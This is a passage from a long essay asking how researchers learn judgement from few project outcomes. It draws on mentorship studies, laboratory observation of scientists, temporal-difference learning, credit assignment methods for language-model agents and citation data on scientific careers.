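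Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, that a grader can give partial credit, and that a bit of information about success at the task may be worth more than a bit about the wording of an internet comment. In a later essay, *How well does RL scale*, he estimated that developers would need about a million times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from one generation of GPT models, and wrote that this is consistent with the low information per attempt. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data on scaling were thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast, but it did not address the number of bits per attempt.

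Partial credit seems to help, at least in small models. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a model with 0.8 billion parameters learned to answer questions using a search tool. Either of two rewards that gave partial credit worked better than a reward for only exactly correct answers, even when the test counted only exact answers. The result held in all three repetitions, which used only one model and one training set.

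The fullest reply to Ord and Patel is a 2026 blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*. Its author, who had at first agreed with them, accepts the bit count but asks why models often improve a lot within ten training steps. He or she speculates that the few bits are all about the task. Pretraining supplies many more bits, but most of them concern which word comes next and are largely noise for someone who wants the task done. On this account, reinforcement learning works only if the model is already a few bits away from the desired behaviour, so it could not teach a model language from scratch.

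*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) reports that a language model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91% when reinforcement learning adjusted only 13 numbers in the model, 208 bits in all. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The result supports the claim that the model already had most of the ability it needed before this training. The model may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make the task easier but would also fit that claim.

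But the model took far more than a few dozen attempts to find those 208 bits. It trained on 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, which makes about 90,000 rewards. Morris and colleagues think repetition is partly why the method works. When a model tries the same problem several times, the features that affect success keep appearing with high rewards, while the irrelevant ones cancel out. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says models usually make hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, while a student makes one or two at a textbook problem. A researcher rarely gets even a second attempt at a project, because after the first she already knows how it turned out.

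## What mentors pass on

A researcher can't rerun a project to find out which of her decisions mattered, but she can ask a mentor who has made similar ones. The mentor's answer is about a single decision, so she doesn't have to work out which of many decisions it applies to. Nanda compares a mentor's answers to supervised labels, and research done alone to slow reinforcement learning. He advises students to predict their mentor's answer before hearing it, then work out what the mentor knew that they didn't. A student who does this follows much the same steps as a model in supervised training, which predicts a label and is then adjusted according to its error.

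If mentors do most of the teaching, people's success in acquiring taste tells us little about learning from sparse reward.

Students of successful mentors tend to succeed, but this could happen even if mentors taught them nothing, because strong students may seek out the best mentors. A famous mentor can also recommend a student for jobs, add a well-known name to the student's papers and pay for equipment. A study of mentoring is evidence about research taste only to the extent that it can rule out these explanations.

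### Students who lost their professors

Assigning students to professors at random would rule out selection, but universities don't do this. The nearest substitute is the Nazi government's dismissal of professors. In April 1933 the new government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, to which most German professors belonged. By the end of 1934 the universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. These 41 were unusually good, and their articles accounted for nearly half of the profession's citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, while Munich and Hamburg lost none.

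In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the dismissals to study all 690 people in his records who earned a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938. He scored each professor by counting citations to their articles published in leading journals from 1925 to 1932, then dividing by eight, the number of years. A professor with two such articles, cited ten and six times, scores 2. A department's quality is the average score of its professors. Each professor's score is fixed, so the average changes only when someone joins or leaves.

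He then estimated an equation of roughly this form:

student's outcome = *a* × faculty quality + *b* × students per professor + department effect + year effect + student's traits

The department effect absorbs lasting differences, such as Göttingen's reputation, and the year effect absorbs changes that affected all of German mathematics at once. To estimate *a* and *b*, Waldinger used only the changes in quality and student numbers that the dismissals caused. The table shows what he found for a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) in faculty quality.

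| Outcome | Average for all students | Gain from better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Received any citations in their lifetime | 30% | 16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 |

Selection does not easily explain these large effects. Even the students who graduated in 1938 had entered university in 1930 on average, before anyone could have planned around the dismissals. Some selection could still have occurred through transfers, which were common at the time. Class size does not explain the effects either, since the equation estimates its effect separately, and Waldinger told Inside Higher Ed that he had ruled out the drop in faculty numbers alone as the cause. Equipment is also an unlikely cause, because mathematicians need little of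 it and the dismissals left the libraries intact.

The study is much less informative about what the students lost. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated immediately, taking with them their teaching, recommendations and friendships with journal editors. Waldinger expects a better university to give students "superior skills and contacts". Contacts would matter a great deal for becoming a professor and less for citations decades later, though a professorship also gives a mathematician time to write papers that others cite. Because he measured whole departments, the effect includes lectures, seminars and conversations with other professors as well as a supervisor's advice.

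### Sorting students and teaching them

Most studies of mentors have no such shock to use, and the way students sort themselves among advisors can badly bias the results. Suppose a department has ten strong students, each with a 50% chance of a successful career, and ten weaker ones, each with a 10% chance. Their advisors have no effect on these odds. Eight of the strong students and two of the weaker ones choose a famous professor, and the rest go to her colleague. On average, 42% of her students succeed and 18% of his do. The whole gap comes from which students chose her, though she appears to have more than doubled their chances.

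The department's average is 30% however the students divide themselves among professors. So a researcher can remove the effect of sorting within a department by comparing whole departments as their professors change.

Angrist and Diederichs (2025), in *Dissertation Paths*, made both comparisons for economics. They linked about 8,000 graduates of eight elite American universities to their advisors and counted the articles each graduate published in widely cited journals in the six years after the doctorate. The average was 1.5. Among individual students, those with at least one advisor in the top tenth for research published 0.69 more articles than the others. Students also published more when their advisors' earlier students had published more, with each extra article per earlier student associated with 0.43 more articles for the new student.

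Most of this became weak or uncertain when Angrist and Diederichs compared averages for each school over time. Only the advisors' own research kept a clear effect. When the average advisor had published one more article in the previous five years, students went on to publish about 0.16 more. The success of an advisor's earlier students no longer predicted much, which casts some doubt on the idea that some people have a gift for teaching research. When advisors whose earlier students had been outstandingly successful moved to a new school, graduates there hardly improved. But a new advisor works with only a few of a school's students, so a real benefit to those few could disappear in the average.

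The remaining effect has several possible causes. An advisor who is busy with her own research may show students how to make decisions in current research, or she may know the right editors. The school averages also can't remove the effect of sorting between schools, such as when a prominent researcher's arrival attracts better applicants.

Other results from the same study are evidence against the idea that mentors are a source of dense feedback. The busiest tenth of advisors handled about half of all advising relationships, yet their students did no worse than others, and graduates of large cohorts published about as much as graduates of small ones. If researchers learned mainly from frequent feedback, students who got a smaller share of an advisor's time should have done worse. Students who had published with an advisor before graduating also went on to publish no more than those who had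 published without one, although joint work presumably brings more comments on individual decisions than a monthly meeting does. Classmates and younger faculty may give students feedback when an advisor is busy. Article counts may also miss what good advice improves.

Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) found a different result in mathematics. In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, they studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960, and measured success by how many students each person went on to train. That number rises with publications and is much higher for members of the US National Academy of Sciences. They shuffled the links between mentors and students a thousand times, keeping everyone's graduation date and number of students, to find out what chance alone would produce.

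Mathematicians whose mentors trained fewer than three students went on to train 37% more students than expected. When a mentor trained ten or more, students from the first third of the mentor's career went on to train 29% more than expected, and students from the last third trained 31% fewer.

By the last third of a career, a mentor has seen many more projects succeed and fail, and is usually better known. If students gained mainly from a mentor's experience or prestige, those trained in this period should have done best. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that prolific mentors may give each student less attention as they age, in which case attention would be what the later students lacked. They also suggest that ambitious students may prefer mentors who are still early in their careers, and they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Amaral was less cautious when he told R&D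 World that "mentorship does play a role". One good reason to trust the data is that mathematicians don't normally put their names on their students' papers, so a student's success doesn't directly add to the mentor's own record.

The pattern may be specific to mathematics. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, found that young life scientists had slightly better prospects if their postdoctoral mentor was more senior. Life science laboratories need money and staff, which older scientists tend to have.

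### Good judgement or a good introduction

Even if selection could be ruled out completely, a mentor might help a student by introducing her to people rather than by improving her decisions, and an AI system would gain nothing from the introductions.

In *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, Li, Aste and colleagues (2019) studied 22,601 scientists in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics whose careers had lasted at least twenty years. They formed nearly 4,900 pairs with similar publication counts, citation counts and institutional prestige in their first three years. Only one scientist in each pair had coauthored a paper in those years with a scientist in the top 5% of the field by citations. From the fourth year to the twentieth, new papers by the scientists with an early top coauthor received 15% (neuroscience) to 38% (physics) more citations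 than those by their matches.

Scientists with matching records can still differ in talent, which a senior scientist may notice before it shows in their publications. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, though they think the collaboration itself is the more likely cause. If they are right, much of the benefit seems to come from access, since the scientists with a top coauthor early on kept getting more chances to write with top scientists later. One joint paper, perhaps with many other authors, also seems to offer little opportunity to teach someone how to choose problems.

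Some of their results are consistent with learning. Among scientists who were not in the top tenth of their field on any early measure, those with an early top coauthor later received more citations, even for papers they wrote without any top scientist. What they gained from the collaboration could as easily have been reputation as skill. For scientists in the top tenth on all three measures, an early top coauthor made no difference.

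The same ambiguity affects what Sekara and colleagues (2018) called the chaperone effect. As Li and colleagues summarise it, scientists are far more likely to publish in a high-impact journal as the senior author if they have already published there as a junior one. *Cumulative advantage and citation performance of repeat authors in scholarly journals* describes the senior coauthor's role as helping the junior one towards senior authorship. A chaperone may teach a newcomer what questions the journal's editors consider important, which would be part of research taste, but the newcomer may also just become a familiar name.

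In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020), Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi come closer to separating the effect of a mentor's prestige from that of their teaching. They followed tens of thousands of scientists from 1960 onwards. Uzzi told Chemistry World that having a mentor who *later* won a prize doubled or quadrupled a scientist's chance of a "superstar career", which included election to the National Academy of Sciences and citations in the top quarter of the field. A prize can't help a student's career before it is awarded. But a future winner may already be well known and well funded, and good students may already seek her out.

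*Mentorship, memory, and honor* reports that the models in this research explained 34% to 44% of the variation in success, while Angrist and Diederichs could explain at most 14% for economists. But the higher figures cover every factor in the models, and the mentor's share may be much smaller.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi also found that scientists had their greatest impact when they were intellectually independent of their mentors. If mentors helped mainly by handing down good topics, the students who stayed closest to those topics should have done best. The finding fits better with the idea that mentors pass on a general way of judging problems, which students can use elsewhere. Selection could also explain this finding, since the ablest students may be the most willing to work independently.

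Liénard and colleagues tried to measure the intellectual side of mentoring directly. They studied 18,856 people, mostly in neuroscience, who had one mentor for the doctorate and another afterwards. They compared the wording of each trainee's abstracts with that of both mentors' abstracts, and the mentors' with each other's, leaving out papers they had written together. Trainees were more likely to stay in research and train others if their work resembled that of both mentors while the two mentors' work differed. Liénard and colleagues conclude that successful trainees combine two kinds of expertise, and note that two unlike mentors also give a trainee two separate sets of contacts.

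They also checked for some forms of selection. Trainees who moved from a less prolific mentor to a more prolific one had no extra advantage, and neither did those who moved into the field of a thriving second mentor. These checks address particular career strategies and can't rule out differences in ability. The mentors' seniority and the number of people they trained improved the predictions more than similarity in writing did. This is mild evidence for access, although a mentor who trains many people may also be good at training them.

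Having more than one mentor seems to help in other fields. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and neighbouring parts of physics and chemistry, and found that those with several doctoral supervisors went on to train more students. If verdicts work like labels, we should expect this, because a second supervisor can catch mistakes that the first one always makes. Students whose supervisors came from very different specialities were more likely to train many people, but also more likely to train none. Perhaps conflicting labels are harder to learn from, or perhaps projects that combine distant fields are risky.

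None of these studies measured judgement itself. A direct test would be to give former students of different mentors the same research proposals, with names removed, and ask them which ones would work. Connections to editors wouldn't help anyone with that task. If a university assigned students to mentors at random, and some mentors' students improved more than others during their training, it would be hard to explain the difference by anything but teaching.

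### What the written instructions leave out

The evidence against access is better for a much narrower kind of skill. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for know-how that people have but have not written down, or cannot. The sociologist Harry Collins studied it in laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser. He found that laboratories got one to work only after personal contact with people who had already done so. He later found that personal contact mattered similarly when physicists tried to reproduce measurements of the quality of sapphire, meaning how little energy a vibrating crystal loses.

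Prestige can win someone a job or a citation, but it can't make a laser work, so the visitors in Collins's cases must have learned something, or at least brought something useful home. Selection is harder to rule out, because the most determined laboratories may also have been the ones that made the effort to visit.

Still, building a laser is a different skill from research taste. The builder finds out quickly whether the laser works and already knows that one can be built, while a student choosing a problem has neither advantage. The laser cases show that competent scientists can read the published account and still fail, which makes it more plausible that papers also omit the reasoning behind larger decisions. They don't show that such reasoning is impossible to write down, since authors also leave things out because a journal has no space, because they don't realise that a detail matters,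 or because they want to stay ahead of their rivals.

### What a model could learn from mentors

A language model can read far more papers than any student. It can also read theses, textbooks, published reviews and essays of advice such as Nanda's. These texts contain many of the general rules that mentors repeat, but few judgments made about particular decisions before anyone knew the result, because mentors often give those in conversation.

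Some of the missing material exists in private writing, such as mentors' comments on drafts, replies to messages about strange plots, and code reviews. A laboratory could collect these exchanges with its members' consent, and it could record its meetings. The comments alone would be of limited use, because "I'd drop this" means little without the plot it refers to, the student's other options and, ideally, what happened next.

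A model could learn some of a mentor's tacit knowledge, because supervised learning needs the right answer but not an explanation. A mentor who can't say why one experiment looks more promising than another can still pick one, and a model might learn a rule from a thousand such picks that she could never have stated. It would also learn her mistakes. Manual skills are harder to learn this way, because the relevant knowledge may lie in how someone tightens a screw or listens to a pump, which no list of choices would capture. Machine learning researchers do nearly all their work on computers, so a recording of their screens would miss much less.

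The value of collecting these verdicts depends on how much of a mentor's effect comes from teaching. The students Waldinger studied lost something important, but if it was mostly contacts, a model would gain little from training on their professors' advice. People would then have to get their judgement mainly from their own projects or from what they knew beforehand, and it would again be unclear how they learn it from so few outcomes.

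## How researchers judge their own work before the outcome is known

A researcher whose mentor is away for a month still gets feedback by comparing each experiment's result with what she expected. She may also sense halfway through a project that it is going badly, and know which decision caused the trouble. Judgements like these could solve much of the credit assignment problem, since they come early and concern only a few decisions at a time. But they help only if they are accurate, and we still need to explain how she became able to make them.

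### Surprises in the laboratory

In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. As he explains in *How scientists think*, he followed 19 projects and recorded the weekly meetings at which one scientist presented results and the others questioned them. He used recordings because the scientists often couldn't remember afterwards how an idea had developed.

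In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein, Dunbar and colleagues (2004) analysed four meetings from each of three laboratories. The scientists discussed 28 projects, 165 experiments and 417 results, 223 of which contradicted their predictions. On average, each project tested the scientists' predictions about 15 times, and they were wrong about eight times, long before anyone could say how the project would turn out.

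The scientists rarely changed their theories after the first surprising result. They followed up 154 of the 223 contrary results, and 84 of those appeared again.

| Contrary result | Number | Scientists blamed the method | Scientists reconsidered the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 223 | 196 (88%) | 27 (12%) |
| After it appeared again | 84 | 33 (39%) | 51 (61%) |

Interviews suggested that the scientists were cautious about surprising results because they knew how often experiments go wrong. As a rough illustration, 20 of every 100 surprises might be real effects and 80 might come from mistakes such as a wrong incubation temperature. If repeating the experiments reproduces all the real effects but only a quarter of the mistakes, 20 of each remain, and the chance that a surprise is real rises from 20% to 50%. A newcomer who doesn't know how common mistakes are can't make this calculation.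 An experienced scientist's reaction to a single odd result therefore draws on many earlier experiments.

Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker looked more closely at four meetings of one laboratory, which they chose because it had many expected and unexpected findings. The scientists had expected 22 of the findings, 18 were unexpected, and another 30 came from exploratory experiments for which they had made no prediction. The group exchanged comments 176 times about the unexpected findings and 23 times about the expected ones. Ten of the unexpected findings contradicted the presenter's hypothesis, and eight of those led someone to propose a new hypothesis. Dunbar found that scientists ignored some surprises, mainly early in a project when the surprise challenged only a secondary assumption.

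Dunbar also says that presenters made little attempt to explain surprises away, which seems at odds with the 196 results that scientists first blamed on the method. The two findings may not conflict, because the analyses cover different sets of meetings and use different categories. A scientist who suspects the incubation temperature and reruns the experiment is also still taking the surprise seriously.

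Colleagues corrected many of the presenter's conclusions on the spot. In an HIV laboratory, a postdoctoral researcher drew 11 conclusions from five sets of findings, and the others narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. In another laboratory, a researcher expected immune cells that cause a heart disease to go to the heart and cells that cause a joint disease to go to the joints, but he found both kinds in both places. The director asked what the two kinds had in common that let them in, and over several rounds of discussion the group concluded that one mechanism lets the cells into an organ and another starts the disease.

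Dunbar asked this researcher one week, one month, three months and nine months later how the discovery had happened. The researcher never recalled the analogies people had used or that the group had worked out the answer together. Dunbar adds that such steps are often missing from laboratory notebooks too. A developer who trained a model on notebooks and interviews would miss much of the reasoning that led to the result.

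These recordings show that scientists get a lot of feedback before a project ends, but they don't show that anyone's judgement improved. All the laboratories were successful, so there is no weaker group to compare them with. Dunbar thought the scientists reasoned the same way about routine results and breakthroughs. He put their success down to their choice of difficult, risky topics, and a meeting about this week's results gives little feedback on that choice.

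Fugelsang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which 32 participants judged whether a red pill made people happy. Each participant first read an explanation that made the effect seem plausible or implausible, or a neutral one, and then saw 40 cases, rating the pill after every ten. Strong evidence moved their ratings by 2.03 points more than weak evidence when the effect seemed plausible, but by only 1.27 points when it didn't. By the fortieth case this difference was no longer statistically significant, though that doesn't show it had disappeared. The participants' expectations affected how much they learned from each early observation, as seemed to happen with the biologists.

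### What researchers say they notice

Researchers also describe feelings that no recording would pick up. Nanda advises people to write down predictions and review their failures, but he also says he can feel uneasy about a hypothesis he would like to believe, as if something were unstable. He then looks for the cause and designs an experiment to test it. A good design feels clean to him, while with a poor one he can think of many other explanations. He also feels drawn to unexpected structure in a result and bored by other results.

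Sutskever told Patel that he looks for beauty, simplicity and a correct inspiration from the brain. The more of these an idea has, the more he trusts it, and that trust keeps him going when experiments contradict the idea. He needs it because a failed experiment may only mean the code has a bug, and he can't tell from the data alone whether to keep debugging or give up. The biologists had the same problem when they blamed the method for 196 results. A strong belief helps if it is right, but it can also stop a researcher from ever accepting that she is wrong.

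Testing a research idea can take months, so in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) the interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggests quicker ways to get more feedback on the choice of problem. A student can list her ideas, ask a mentor to score each one from 1 to 10, and discuss the scores she still disagrees with after some thought. She can also watch what happens when other people try ideas she has had. Olah says that someone who puts effort into brainstorming has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she tries, so the only drawback is some disappointment at seeing her idea in someone else's paper. His other exercises include asking researchers how they choose problems, reading the history of science, and looking for ways her own community's taste has been wrong.

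Olah accepts that a mentor's scores are worse feedback than trying the idea, but expects to get orders of magnitude more of them. How much the extra scores help depends on whether their errors are independent. If a score matches an idea's merit 60% of the time and an outcome matches it 70% of the time, four independent scores give about as much information as one outcome, and 100 give as much as about 24 outcomes, or eight years of projects at three a year. But one mentor's scores all reflect the same blind spots, so the real gain is smaller.

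Some replies that Olah reproduces raise this worry. Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher, wrote that most of his errors came from listening to the criticism of mentors he respected. Sergey Gorbunov went further and advised students to ignore established researchers. Olah saw some truth in Szegedy's point but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to give advice.

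All of this evidence is self-reported. Olah thinks his taste has improved and that exercises like these helped him and a few people he mentored, but he calls his note rough and has no comparison group. The case of the researcher who forgot how his own discovery happened is a reason to be cautious about such accounts. The unease Nanda describes may be a response to real flaws in a hypothesis, or he may better remember the times when he felt uneasy and then found a flaw.

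### How a machine scores unfinished work

Temporal-difference learning is a standard way for a machine to learn a value function. The learner keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of how well things will end from each situation *s*, and after every step it makes this adjustment:

*V*(*s*ₜ) ← *V*(*s*ₜ) + α[*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)]

Here *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, *s*ₜ₊₁ is the next situation, and *r*ₜ₊₁ is any reward the learner receives in between. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight of later rewards relative to immediate ones. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The arrow means the new value replaces the old one. The part in square brackets, the temporal-difference error, measures how much better or worse things look after the step than before it.

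Suppose the researcher whose model got worse at subtraction gives a project with one odd run a 40% chance of ending well, and a project whose odd result has held up on repetition a 60% chance. She repeats the run and gets the same result. There is no reward yet, so with γ = 1 the error is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. With α = 0.1, she raises her estimate for projects with one odd run from 0.40 to 0.42, months before any reviewer reads the paper.

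In temporal-difference learning, her figure of 60% comes from estimates of later situations, which depend on estimates of still later ones, until the last estimate depends on a real outcome. If she is wrong about how projects end, the updates will carry that mistake back to her earliest estimates.

Many current methods for training language models don't use a value function. *Self-Credit* (2026) reports that agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions, usually receive a single reward of 1 or 0 after the final answer. GRPO, a common training method, compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this average reflects the agent's prospects at the start and doesn't capture how they change along the way.

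If an agent usually solves a task half the time, a successful attempt scores 0.5 above average, and GRPO credits every step in it. But one step might have found the crucial bug and raised the chance of success from 50% to 95%, before a careless step cut it to 40% and a clever repair saved the attempt. An accurate value function would give these steps +0.45, −0.55 and +0.60. The scores still add up to 0.5, but the careless step now gets a negative one.

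*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, argues that credit assignment gets harder as attempts become longer and more complex. Developers have tried several ways to score the intermediate steps. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes AgentPRM, which uses temporal-difference estimates to score actions by how promising they are and how much progress they make. Another method finishes the task many times from the same point and scores that point by the fraction of continuations that succeed, so 12 successes out of 16 give a score of 0.75. A researcher can't finish her project 16 times, so she has to score her steps using her experience of other projects.

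Hindsight methods are closer to what people do. After an attempt ends, a language model reviews it and judges which steps mattered, much as Nanda's researcher does after a failure. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a signal that takes less compute, the probability the model assigned to its own response at each step, to set how far to credit the individual step instead of the whole attempt. The method had the highest average success rates of those compared on simulated household tasks and online shopping, but these tasks are far shorter than a research project and have a clear ending.

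Value functions may also be hard to learn for long reasoning. Patel raised an objection, which he attributed to the developers of DeepSeek R1, that there are so many possible paths that a system may struggle to predict the outcome from the middle of one. A programmer may also pursue a wrong idea, go back and then succeed, so a mistake partway through doesn't necessarily predict failure. Sutskever thought this objection showed too little faith in deep learning. But he also said that a system can learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly. For a researcher who finishes three projects a year, that slower learning could take longer than her career.

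### A milestone every ten decisions

The example of a project with 100 independent decisions shows how much time a value function could save. The researcher tried to estimate the effect of her habit of running a pilot first, which was one unit. Using only final totals, she needed about 99 projects to reduce the standard error of her estimate to the size of that effect.

If a milestone after every ten decisions showed her exactly how much value the project had gained so far, the change from one milestone to the next would include only nine other decisions. The noise variance would then be 9 instead of 99, and nine projects would be enough. At three projects a year, she would need three years instead of 33.

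The milestones don't have to be perfect. If each reading has an independent error with variance *v*, the difference between two readings has a noise variance of 9 + 2*v*. This is below 99 as long as *v* is below 45, so she still learns more about the pilot from readings that are typically off by six units than from the final total.

A consistent bias does much more harm. Pilots use small models, which give unimpressive plots. Suppose that running a pilot adds one unit to the project's real value, but the researcher underestimates her progress by two units whenever she has run one. The pilot then seems to lower the project's value by one unit. This table shows the chance that she reaches the right conclusion about pilots.

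| Projects | Final totals only | Reliable milestones | Biased milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 62% | 84% | 16% |
| 36 | 73% | 98% | 2% |
| 99 | 84% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

If a researcher's milestones are biased, she becomes more certain of the wrong answer as she gains experience. Once she stops running pilots, she also stops collecting the evidence that could change her mind.

She could discover the bias by checking her milestones against what happens later. Ninety decisions lie between the first milestone and the outcome, so she would need about 90 projects to measure a bias in that milestone to within one unit. If the second milestone is reliable, she can check the first against it instead, and ten projects are enough because only ten decisions lie between them. Temporal-difference learning gets much of its speed from short comparisons like this. But if unimpressive plots lower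 all her readings equally, comparing milestones with each other won't reveal the bias, and she can detect it only by comparing them with the outcome. The bias is then hardest to correct in her earliest judgements, including her choice of problem.

Reward shaping means adding rewards for progress before the final reward. In a well-known example, a program learning to ride a bicycle got a bonus for moving towards its goal and no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus on every lap. A researcher who congratulates herself on every striking plot could similarly keep making plots without getting closer to an answer.

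Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of bonus avoids this problem. The developer gives every situation *s* a score Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds this bonus when the learner moves from *s* to a new situation *s*′:

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

With γ = 1, a learner that leaves a state and returns to it gets no net bonus, because its gains and losses along the way cancel. Over a whole task, the bonuses add up to the last potential minus the first. If every ending has the same potential, that total doesn't depend on what the learner does in between. The bonuses therefore can't change which strategy is best, even if the potentials are badly wrong, but they can change how quickly the learner finds it.

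The proof is somewhat reassuring for a researcher whose enthusiasm is a poor guide, but when her excitement about a project turns out to have been misplaced, she has to count a loss as large as her earlier enjoyment and connect it to the decisions that caused the excitement. She can do this in a review after a failed project. The proof is also about which strategy is best, and doesn't guarantee that she will find it in 30 projects.

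### Surprise and written criticism

A machine can also generate its own reward. In curiosity-driven learning, it predicts its next observation and receives a bonus that grows with its prediction error. The bonus leads it to explore places it can't yet predict, even without external reward. As its predictions about a place improve, the bonus there shrinks and it explores elsewhere.

The simplest version of curiosity, which rewards prediction error, fails on random noise. A system that finds a screen of static can watch it forever, because it can never predict the next image. The biologists Dunbar studied had a similar problem. More than half of their results surprised them, and many of the surprises probably came from faulty procedures, so they repeated the experiments. Some machine learning methods use a related remedy, rewarding improvement in the system's predictions instead of error, so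 that static soon stops producing reward. Curiosity can lead a researcher to a result she doesn't understand, but the result may still be of no use to anyone once she understands it.

Written criticism can carry more detail than a score. The best-known method that learns from it is GEPA. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and claimed in their paper's title that it can outperform reinforcement learning. GEPA runs an AI system on some tasks and records what the system did, along with comments on how it went. A language model uses these records to identify what went wrong and rewrite the system's instructions. GEPA then tests the new instructions, keeps the versions that do well and repeats the process. The underlying model doesn't change, so whatever the system learns has to fit in its instructions.

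*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested whether such lessons add up over two batches of command-line tasks carried out by an agent. GEPA's instructions grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first batch and 195 after the second. Most of the added text was named lessons about particular tasks, and some of it seemed to be specific information copied from the first batch. The paper connects this with negative transfer, where lessons from some tasks made the agent worse at others. People reviewing a failure can make the same mistake if they remember the particular bug but miss the habit that let it through.

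Later work tries to improve the criticism. *AdaGEPA* (2026) adapts how the method allocates feedback, and *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) studies which evidence the model should read before it rewrites anything. The model can learn something from a few failures because it has already learned from an enormous amount of text what bugs look like and how people fix them.

### Where the signal comes from

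In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever concluded that emotions may shape the human value function in an important way that is "hardcoded by evolution". He thinks emotions work in so many situations because they are simple, though he pointed out that hunger misleads people when food is plentiful. He thinks a teenage driver also relies on her value function, since she can sense immediately how badly she is driving.

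The brain damage case is weak evidence about research. Sutskever was recalling one patient he had read about, and an injury that removes emotion may damage other abilities too. The case does suggest that an intelligent person without some sense of what matters can be unable to make decisions, but it doesn't show that the same sense helps researchers tell a good experiment from a bad one.

In *You can't skip exploration*, Oliver Sourbut argues that researchers have to learn from experiments which experiments are worth doing. He describes taste as rules of thumb that only partly generalise beyond the cases they were learned from. Researchers can get some of this experience indirectly, from textbooks or from talking to experts. He sees the fun of play as an early form of taste that evolved because play teaches young animals about their bodies and surroundings. Sourbut allows that some people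 acquire taste more readily than others, and that habits such as open-mindedness carry over from one field to another.

The two views fit together if evolution supplied a few general rewards and experience taught researchers what leads to them. A researcher may be born liking to understand things and disliking being stuck. After enough experiments, she feels uneasy as soon as she sees a design that will leave her stuck, just as a temporal-difference learner comes to value situations that usually precede a reward. These learned feelings can still mislead her. If she enjoys being right, she may come to prefer experiments whose results she already knows.

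The source of a researcher's internal signal matters for the argument from human researchers because the signal is a prior if she was born with it or was taught it. An inborn value function could be part of the better learning machinery that Sutskever credits people with, but people would still have it before their first project. A signal learned from a mentor would depend on the outcomes of the mentor's projects. In either case, she could learn quickly from a few outcomes of her own, but an AI system without that signal could not do the same from those outcomes alone.

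If she built the signal from her own experience, the human case is more informative about learning from little feedback. Even then, she would have learned mostly from the hundreds of experiments that did or didn't turn out as she predicted. She would need the few dozen outcomes mainly to check that the things she had learned to look for in a project lead to good research. Thirty noisy outcomes might be enough to correct one or two large biases, but not to build a detailed sense of which problems are worth a year of work.

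Sutskever told Patel he thought a language model could pick up a value function from pretraining, but he didn't consider it certain. Even a good value function may not last. Sourbut expects taste to become less useful as a field moves on to questions unlike those that formed it. A researcher who keeps checking her judgement against results should get better over the years, unless her field changes faster than she can learn.

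## Whether scientists' work improves over a career

If researchers learn taste from how their projects turn out, a scientist's thirtieth paper should usually be better than her third, because she has seen 27 more outcomes. Databases list the papers of thousands of scientists and how often each was cited, so we can check whether later papers are cited more.

A test of whether scientists improve has to control for how much they publish. Someone who publishes two papers a year at 30 and six a year at 40 is more likely to write her most cited paper at 40, even if her judgement hasn't changed. The usual solution is to number the papers in order and ignore their dates. If a scientist writes 50 papers and never improves, each has a one in 50 chance of becoming her most cited. If she does improve, her most cited paper should tend to come late in the list.

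### The most cited paper can come at any time

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, ran this test on physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. They selected 2,887 of 236,884 authors, those who had careers of at least 20 years, wrote at least ten papers and published at least once every five years. They scored each paper by the citations it received in its first ten years.

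Most of these physicists published their most cited paper within 20 years of their first one. Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers while keeping the publication dates the same. The shuffled careers showed the same pattern, so changes in how many papers the physicists published over time were enough to explain it. Each physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Sinatra and colleagues call this the random-impact rule, and it also held in six other fields, including biology, chemistry and economics. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn won one for work he published late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

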